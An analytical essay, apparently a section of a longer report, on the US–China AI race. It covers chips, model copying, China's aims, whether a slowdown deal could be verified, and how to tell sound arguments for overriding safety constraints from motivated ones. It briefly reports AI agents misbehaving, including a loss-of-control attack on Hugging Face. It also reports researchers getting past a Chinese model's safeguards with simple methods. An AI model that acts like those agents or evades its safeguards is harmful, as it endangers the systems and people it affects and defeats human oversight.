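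The last danger is that the United States might slow down too much by accident. Estimates of its lead range from four to eight months, so a government that slowed down by six months could find that the lead had been only four. Parrack argues that even then the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China and use some of them for defence. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else. This is reassuring if the number of AI workers decides who is stronger, but less so if a slightly better model can defeat many weaker ones.

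Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow progress at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved. A steadier pace could prevent some of these problems, but nobody has shown that it would save as much time as it takes.

### Chips, copying and theft

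Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls seem to hurt Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Ahmed also lists export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

Export controls have drawbacks too. They give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and Arbel and Tokson note that Chinese laboratories have had to become good at doing more with less. The controls also work slowly, because chips already in China keep running. But they can preserve the US lead in computing power without requiring American companies to rush.

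Copying can erase a lead in capability however fast the leader develops AI. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to campaigns by three Chinese companies using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Arbel and Tokson. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models.

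Some knowledge spreads without wrongdoing. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be worse, because anyone who steals them has the model. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that American laboratories are not on track to protect their weights against a foreign government. Racing offers little protection against this, because the thief gets a better model sooner. Slowing down could give companies time to improve their security, if they used it for that. Stolen weights would not close the gap in computing power, though, since China would still need chips to run the model.

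### What China wants

Chinese government plans focus mostly on using AI. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 percent use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and has no target for superintelligence.

In its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), the Communist Party calls for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications and promises extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Huxiu, China spoke of helping poorer countries close the digital divide.

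Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", that there was little evidence of a national effort in China to reach superintelligence first. Critics like him think American companies and officials have projected their own ambitions onto China. China's published AI plans support this view. They concentrate on factories and hospitals, which a government trying to win such a race would have little reason to do.

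The developers are more ambitious. Liang has said DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence. In autumn 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Wu's announcement when it warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

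That warning does not depend on China racing for superintelligence today. A country that follows a few months behind will overtake a leader that stops for a year, even if it never planned to. Governments can also change their aims quickly, as Stalin did when he turned a small atomic project into a crash programme after Hiroshima. If Chinese leaders saw the United States stop, they might decide that a lead they had considered out of reach was now possible. They would not need to announce the change, so their published plans would be a poor guide to it.

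There is also good evidence that China has a strategy for winning customers. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a directive from the State Council to build an open-source AI system with "international influence". The committee reports that Chinese developers sell at a loss with help from state funds, and that some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. A pause in American frontier development would help this strategy by letting cheaper Chinese models catch up in quality. Pacing would help it less if American companies kept selling and improving their existing models.

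A Chinese lead would make accidents or misuse more likely if Chinese developers are also more careless than American ones. The evidence that they are is mixed. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Fasano and colleagues got past the finished model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple methods that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also found weaker protection in GLM-5.2, which answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did. These findings concern misuse, whereas the most serious known loss-of-control incident, the attack on Hugging Face, involved an American company's agents.

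### Beijing's response and the talks so far

Three days after Amodei's September essay, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments had both expressed concern about AI's dangers. As of early December, Beijing does not seem to have publicly offered to slow its own developers in return for American restraint. The China Daily report on the narrowing gap, published less than a month after the essay, presented fast progress as good news.

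American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai. The hotline for reporting AI incidents is a more practical step, because it could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. None of these arrangements limits how fast either country develops AI.

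The main difficulty in going further is that, as Peter Salib argues, China will not accept permanent second place. The United States could offer to loosen export controls as part of an agreement, but China could keep any chips it received even if the agreement later collapsed.

### Why the AI Futures Project wants a deal

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei's November essay. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI very small, and said little about working with other countries. Lifland replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. America's lead is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in America alone cannot be enough.

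The argument that slowing down would hand the lead to China is strong if safety research needs many years. If a few extra months of well-timed work would remove most of the danger, as Bostrom's most detailed model suggests, the United States might have enough of a lead to do that work without falling behind. Nobody knows how long the research needs, and reducing the risk to a moderate level would take less time than making it very small.

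Even the modest proposals would shorten the lead. Lifland's group estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days after each new model would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. That would use up much of a lead of four to eight months, unless China also slowed down or had less to copy. Anthropic's postponement of a training run would cause a delay of only two or three days.

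Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

A complete pause would use up a six-month lead in six months, and negotiating an agreement with China could take longer than that. The first Soviet–American agreement to limit strategic weapons took two and a half years. A pause might convince Chinese leaders that the danger was real, but they might also take it for a trick or a sign of weakness, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have done. Matching China's research speed during the talks would send a weaker signal but preserve more of the lead.

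### Could either country check a deal?

A treaty limiting AI research would need a way to catch cheating. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They also suggest using auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips.

They also point out that checks need not be perfect in a trust dilemma, because each country wants to keep the agreement if it is confident enough that the other will keep it too. In the example with a 1/2 chance of keeping control, each country must be more than 50 percent confident. If mutual caution were worth 10 instead of 4, about 13 percent would be enough.

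How long a cheating country would need to catch up also matters. Suppose both countries stopped their research, but China secretly continued with part of its computing power. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's figures imply, China would need the following times to close a six-month gap.

| Share of research computing power in secret use | Speed compared with normal | Time to close the gap |
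|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5 years |
| 10% | 32% | 19 months |
| 25% | 50% | 1 year |

Inspectors might therefore have a year or more to find a large secret project, but even a small one could make surprising progress. Stealing an American model would close the gap at once.

The most practical doubt is what inspectors would look for. The AI Futures Project favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and Parrack gives such a limit as an example of pacing. But a data centre that serves customers by day could run experiments at night, and satellite pictures would look the same. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

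Closer inspection would solve part of that problem, but it could also expose military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal such secrets. Katzke and Futerman think countries could reduce this problem by keeping the largest training computers separate from those that run military AI. This would be easier to arrange before armed forces came to depend on shared data centres.

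An agreement between the United States and China would also leave other countries unrestricted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence. When many groups can act alone, the one least worried about the danger is likely to act first, even if the others judge the danger correctly. Few of these projects have enough chips to compete at the frontier today, so the United States and China could slow development a great deal by themselves. They would have less time to bring other countries into the agreement if progress in algorithms made powerful AI much cheaper to build.

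## Telling a sound argument from a motivated one

Both sides of the dispute over AI accuse each other of believing what suits them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, records pessimists who think researchers are in denial because the danger is unsettling. It also records a critic who attributes talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status. Asking people about their motives won't settle such accusations, because motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning to the person doing it. An outsider has to look at what people wrote and did.

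### What experiments show

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the psychological evidence and concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find reasons that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for supporting facts and don't notice that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Strong contrary evidence can still make them accept a conclusion they don't want.

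Motivated reasoning is easiest when evidence is thin, and there is little evidence about how likely a rival is to take the lead or an AI is to escape control. A motivated argument can be detailed and well sourced, because the person making it needs reasons that look respectable.

The best-known experiments on this subject use a lawsuit. In 1993 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave 160 students the same file about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000 over a collision with no witnesses. They randomly assigned each student to one side. The students guessed what a judge who had read the same file had awarded, said what settlement would be fair, and then negotiated in pairs.

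*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were on average $14,527 higher than defendants', even though the researchers rewarded accurate guesses. The judge awarded $30,560. The plaintiffs' idea of a fair settlement was also $17,709 higher on average. Pairs whose figures were further apart were less likely to reach an agreement. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the difference to selective evaluation of the evidence, and reports a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania.

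Listing the weaknesses in one's own case may partly correct the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, repeated the experiment with 98 business students and asked half of them to do this before negotiating. It cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to show it and thought they were immune.

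Later results were less encouraging. When Stark and Milyavsky tried the method on 468 law students, it removed the gap in their predictions of the award but left a gap of about $15,700 in what they considered fair. A study of practising lawyers working on real cases found no benefit. The method may work better on forecasts than on judgements of fairness, and less well when people have a real stake in the outcome.

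People also play down risks when that lets them have something they want. In *Motivated Risk Assessments*, Islam (2021) gave young adults in Sweden a café voucher worth about $2 or $12 during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those with the larger voucher went to cafés more often and came to see going as less dangerous. Their estimates of the danger fell before they went, so a safe visit can't explain the change. The effect was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and mainly concerned the risk they thought they posed to others. AI companies are in a comparable position when they decide whether to release a dangerous model, because most of the people at risk are outside the company.

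An interest can also affect which facts people look for. *Preference for Explainable AI* describes an experiment in which people acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided explanations that might have shown the AI penalising women or non-white borrowers.

### Evidence about AI itself

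Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested how well Germans read simple tables about AI's performance. In one table, 348 people were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied with how human clerks processed their parking permits, while 202 were satisfied and 41 dissatisfied with an automated AI service. The AI did better, with 83 percent satisfied against 78 percent, although the clerks had more satisfied users in total.

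Some participants saw the same numbers with neutral labels instead of "clerks" and "AI". Compared with this group, people whose attitude to AI fitted the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it, and people whose attitude clashed with it were more than 20 points less likely. Both enthusiasts and sceptics made this kind of mistake. The two experiments had more than 4,000 participants and also covered self-driving cars and forecasts of reoffending, but not catastrophic risk.

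Surveys show that experts disagree about catastrophic risk, but not why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and engineers averaged above 3. People's work may shape their beliefs, but someone who already expects AI to be safe is also more likely to join a company that builds it quickly, and someone who expects disaster is more likely to study safety.

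No published experiment appears to have tested whether a financial stake in an AI company, or a career in AI safety, changes a person's estimate of catastrophic risk. Anyone who accuses either group of motivated reasoning is therefore relying on analogies with experiments involving lawsuits and café vouchers.

### Excusing harm by comparing it with something worse

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people who think of themselves as decent can do harm without feeling guilty. One way is advantageous comparison, in which a person compares a harmful act to something worse so that it looks acceptable. His example was the Vietnam War, whose destruction seemed smaller to Americans who believed they were saving the Vietnamese from enslavement by communists. Bandura thought that such excuses depend on judging that milder methods would fail and that the harmful act will prevent more suffering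 than it causes.

A sound argument for overriding a safety constraint rests on the same two judgements as a motivated one. So does a surgeon's decision to amputate an infected leg, which is often right. The argument's form can't show whether it is an excuse, so readers need to check whether the speaker has examined the two judgements or only assumed them.

### Four signs that outsiders can check

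Someone who has compared the harm from delay with the harm a constraint prevents should be able to say roughly how long the delay would be. David Sacks's objection to a 90-day testing window for new models gave people a specific delay to evaluate, but Pete Hegseth's claim that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment included no such figure.

A speaker who is following the evidence should also be able to say what evidence would change the conclusion. Leo Szilard supported the American atomic bomb because he feared a German one, and after Germany's defeat he petitioned against using it on Japan without first offering terms. People who want more evidence before accepting a rule should likewise say how much would be enough. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that an industry facing regulation benefits from doubt because it delays action. It notes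 that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had business ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties don't make the article wrong, but knowing about them would have helped readers judge it.

People looking for an excuse to drop a safety constraint tend to dismiss milder measures without examining them. An official who fears losing a lead could shorten a safety test instead of abolishing it, hire more testers, or protect the lead through export controls and better security. Someone who has considered these options can explain why they would not be enough.

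The hardest sign to fake is applying the argument when it hurts one's own interests. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a proposed rule would cost the United States its lead in AI, and then hears a company say that it would. Let p be the listener's initial estimate, t the chance that the company would say this if it were true, and f the chance that it would say it if it were false. The listener's new estimate should be

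**p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)**

| Speaker | t | f | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from the claim and would make it regardless | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Gains from the claim but is somewhat selective | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Loses from the claim and rarely makes it | 30% | 5% | 80% |

If a company would make the same claim whether or not it was true, hearing the claim gives the listener no evidence for or against it, so the estimate stays at 40 percent. To judge whether the claim is true, the listener has to look at the facts.

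All four signs can mislead. A president answering a reporter has no time to estimate a delay, so a short remark is weak evidence of how carefully he has thought. It is fairer to judge what the speaker's office produces when asked for details. A clever advocate can also invent a figure or name a condition that will never arise. Officials may have made estimates that they can't publish because of secrecy.

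### One rival and many requests

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the US government comments on its planned AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. The proposals included building data centres faster, using more AI in government and loosening copyright restrictions on training data. OpenAI's stated reason was that American AI built on democratic principles should prevail over authoritarian AI built under the Chinese Communist Party.

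Some of these requests do affect competition with China. AI needs a great deal of electricity, and *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Anthropic's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. And if American courts barred AI developers from training on certain books and articles, Chinese developers might still use them.

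If a company cites the same danger to support every request on its list, that danger doesn't help a government decide which requests matter. Faster data centre construction could plausibly affect the lead by months, while the effect of a state law requiring companies to publish safety plans is probably far smaller. Transformer's account also mentions no request that would have burdened OpenAI much. It is a critical account by a journalist who has co-written a paper against the idea of a race with China.

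An earlier claim has held up less well. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Altman may have believed it. An outsider could have suspected a secret programme behind the AI plan China published that year. But no public evidence of such a project has appeared since. Transformer points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on that scale would require. Unlike the scientists who warned of a German bomb, Altman was also asking for money for his own organisation.

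### Warning about China while selling it chips

Some people who cite China as a reason to avoid safety rules also want to sell it advanced AI chips. Sacks, who cited China in opposing the testing order, has also argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed tighter export controls. Meta also funds the American Edge Project's warnings about China. Meta may not share the council's position, but it has at least supported groups whose positions are in tension. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

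There is a serious case for selling the chips. Sales pay for American research, and Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Chinese chipmakers instead. Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. By that definition, rules that keep American products off the market, including limits on chip sales, hurt the United States. Some officials in the Trump administration also doubt that artificial general intelligence is close, so they see less danger in helping Chinese laboratories train better models.

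The two positions are therefore consistent if the lead is measured by share of the world market, but they conflict if it is measured in months of capability or in computing power, because Chinese laboratories lack chips more than anything else. Chhabra told the senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of them.

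Defining the lead as market share also weakens the case against safety tests. Countries compete for markets over many years, so a 30-day wait before a release matters much less than it would in a sprint to superintelligence. Someone who describes a long contest when defending chip sales and a sprint when opposing tests is using "lead" in two different senses.

### The cases compared

The table shows how the four signs apply to cases from both sides of the debate. For people who want a constraint, the second column records whether they said how large it should be. "Unclear" means the available accounts don't give enough information to tell.

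| Argument | Gave a size? | Said what would change the conclusion? | Considered milder measures? | Applied it at their own expense? | Did the premises hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1939: Germany may build the bomb first | No | Yes, in effect, by 1945 | Not relevant | Yes | No |
| Truman, 1950: the Soviet Union can build a hydrogen bomb | No | Yes: international control | No attempt at a mutual ban | Not tested | Yes, but the need for haste is doubtful |
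| Altman, 2017: China has an AGI project | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | No public evidence |
| Open letter, 2023: pause the largest models | Yes: at least six months | Only vaguely | Yes: it spared smaller models | Mixed: Elon Musk signed, then announced xAI | Probably too early |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024: SB 1047 helps China | No | No | Partly: it named faulty clauses | No | China was catching up; the bill's effect is unproven |
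| OpenAI, 2025: state laws weaken America | Unclear | Unclear | Yes: a voluntary partnership | No | The rival was close; the laws' effect is unproven |
| Anthropic, 2025: chip sales help China catch up | Yes: the gap in chips | No | No | Partly | Largely |
| Hegseth, January 2026: slowness is the greater risk | No | No | No | No: he gave up Claude | Unproven |
| Anthropic, February 2026: it can't promise to pause alone | No | Yes: two conditions | Partly: public risk reports | No | Not yet, by its own account |
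| Bostrom, 2026: long delays cost lives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Unknown |
| Sacks, May 2026: a 90-day wait is too long | Yes | Partly: he accepted 30 days | Yes | No | Partly |
| Amodei, November 2026: slow down without pausing | Yes: 60–90 days | No | Yes | Partly: a six-week delay | Unknown |

The last column often doesn't match the others. Andreessen Horowitz had an obvious financial interest in defeating SB 1047 and never estimated how long the bill would delay developers. Yet it was right that Chinese companies were catching up, and right about some flaws in the bill. In the missile gap dispute, the Army and Navy also had an interest in their forecasts, which were the most accurate.

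Sincere people have made large mistakes. Szilard had no commercial reason to exaggerate the German danger, but Germany never came close to a bomb. Many who signed the 2023 letter were probably just as sincere, and the models they feared turned out to be fairly harmless. Many of the Air Force analysts who overestimated the Soviet missile force probably believed their figures.

Truman was right about the Soviet hydrogen bomb without estimating the harm waiting could do, while Bostrom shows every step of his calculation but relies on guesses that nobody can test yet. The signs are therefore most useful for judging how much checking remains. Readers who disagree with Bostrom can change one number and see how the result changes, but to check Hegseth's claim they first have to find the figures to compare.

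Of those in the table whose argument served a direct financial interest, only Anthropic clearly named evidence that would make it drop the argument, by setting conditions that would oblige it to delay. The table covers twelve cases chosen for their importance, so it can't show how common it is to leave such evidence out, and other readers might score some cases differently.

### The same test for safety advocates

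People who want stronger safety constraints also appeal to extreme stakes, and they have their own interests in doing so. Their organisations raise money by warning of danger, and their reputations suffer if the danger never comes. *Why smart people make weak arguments* adds that academics, artists and writers may accept poor arguments against AI because it threatens their livelihoods.

Treating any risk to the lead over China as decisive is a mistake, and advocates of safety constraints make the same one when they give extinction so much weight that no loss from delay could matter. If applied directly to policy, Bostrom's 2003 calculation would justify a safety test for almost any claimed reduction in risk, whether the test took a week or a decade and however well it worked.

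Some advocates avoid this, such as Eli Lifland, who wants an early pause but also says what the United States should do if talks with China fail. The 2023 letter was weaker on this point because it gave only a loose idea of when training could safely resume.

A company's request for rules deserves closer scrutiny when the rules would mostly burden others. In the December 2025 testimony, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. He wanted the government to block exports even of chips somewhat weaker than the best. Anthropic doesn't sell chips to China, so Nvidia would bear most of the cost, while Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors.

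Still, Anthropic has accepted some lost sales. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based. Its factual claim is also fairly well supported, notably by what DeepSeek's founder has said about the chip ban. This looks like a self-interested argument that is largely right. But Chhabra defended the controls by asking where the United States would be without them, which nobody can observe. His claim would be easier to check if he had said what rate of Chinese progress would show that the controls were failing.

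One way to test Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is to ask which company a rule would hurt most on the day it took effect. By that test, the charge is stronger against expensive audits than against Amodei's proposed speed limit.

### What defenders of a constraint should prepare

Defenders of a safety constraint should expect to hear the argument against delay late in the process, from people who believe it. Sacks called Trump on the morning of the planned signing, when supporters of the testing order had almost no time to reply. Preparing evidence in advance is more useful than accusing opponents of bias, which is unlikely to help because people in the lawsuit experiments readily saw bias in others but not in themselves.

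To tell a sound argument from a motivated one, people most need a measurement of how much the constraint delays AI development. That measurement is still missing for California's SB 53. Companies rarely publish the dates that would show the delay, but they could give them to a regulator in confidence.

Both sides should write down their forecasts before the results come in. Kunda reports that people reason more carefully when they expect to have to justify their judgements, but only if they know this before they see the evidence. Stark and Milyavsky's results suggest asking for checkable forecasts, such as how many days a rule will add, rather than whether the burden is fair. Each side could also list the weaknesses in its own case.

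A constraint also needs a stated condition for lifting it, and that condition should allow for how slowly evidence builds up. If n tests find no serious fault, the rate of such faults could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n, by a common statistical rule. At the recent pace of six major releases every three months, a year of testing would cover 24 models. If all 24 passed, as many as one model in eight could still have a serious fault.

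Suppose the tests are worth the wait if at least one model in 50 has such a fault. Showing that the fault is rarer than that would take about 150 clean results, or more than six years at that pace, so one year of clean results is a poor reason to abolish the tests. But defenders have to name the threshold before testing starts. Otherwise they could keep any test forever by saying that the next model might be dangerous. They should also review the threshold as models change, because results from old models become less informative about new ones.

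When the argument is about rivals, defenders of a constraint should say which lead they mean, how large it is and how much of it the constraint would use up. A 30-day halt to research could use up a month of the lead, while a 30-day wait before public release would use up much less. Defenders should also say what else would protect the lead, such as export controls or better security against theft, and what they would do if China drew level. "China will slow down too" is a weak answer unless someone can check whether it does.

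Finally, they should concede when the argument for speed is sound, as it is when used against duplicate incident reports or rules that hold back medical AI without making a catastrophe less likely.

Conceding such cases also makes defenders more believable. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a proposed constraint is worthwhile. An advocate who supports every constraint gives the listener no reason to change that estimate. If the advocate instead supports 90 percent of worthwhile constraints and 30 percent of the others, their endorsement should raise the listener's estimate to 67 percent.
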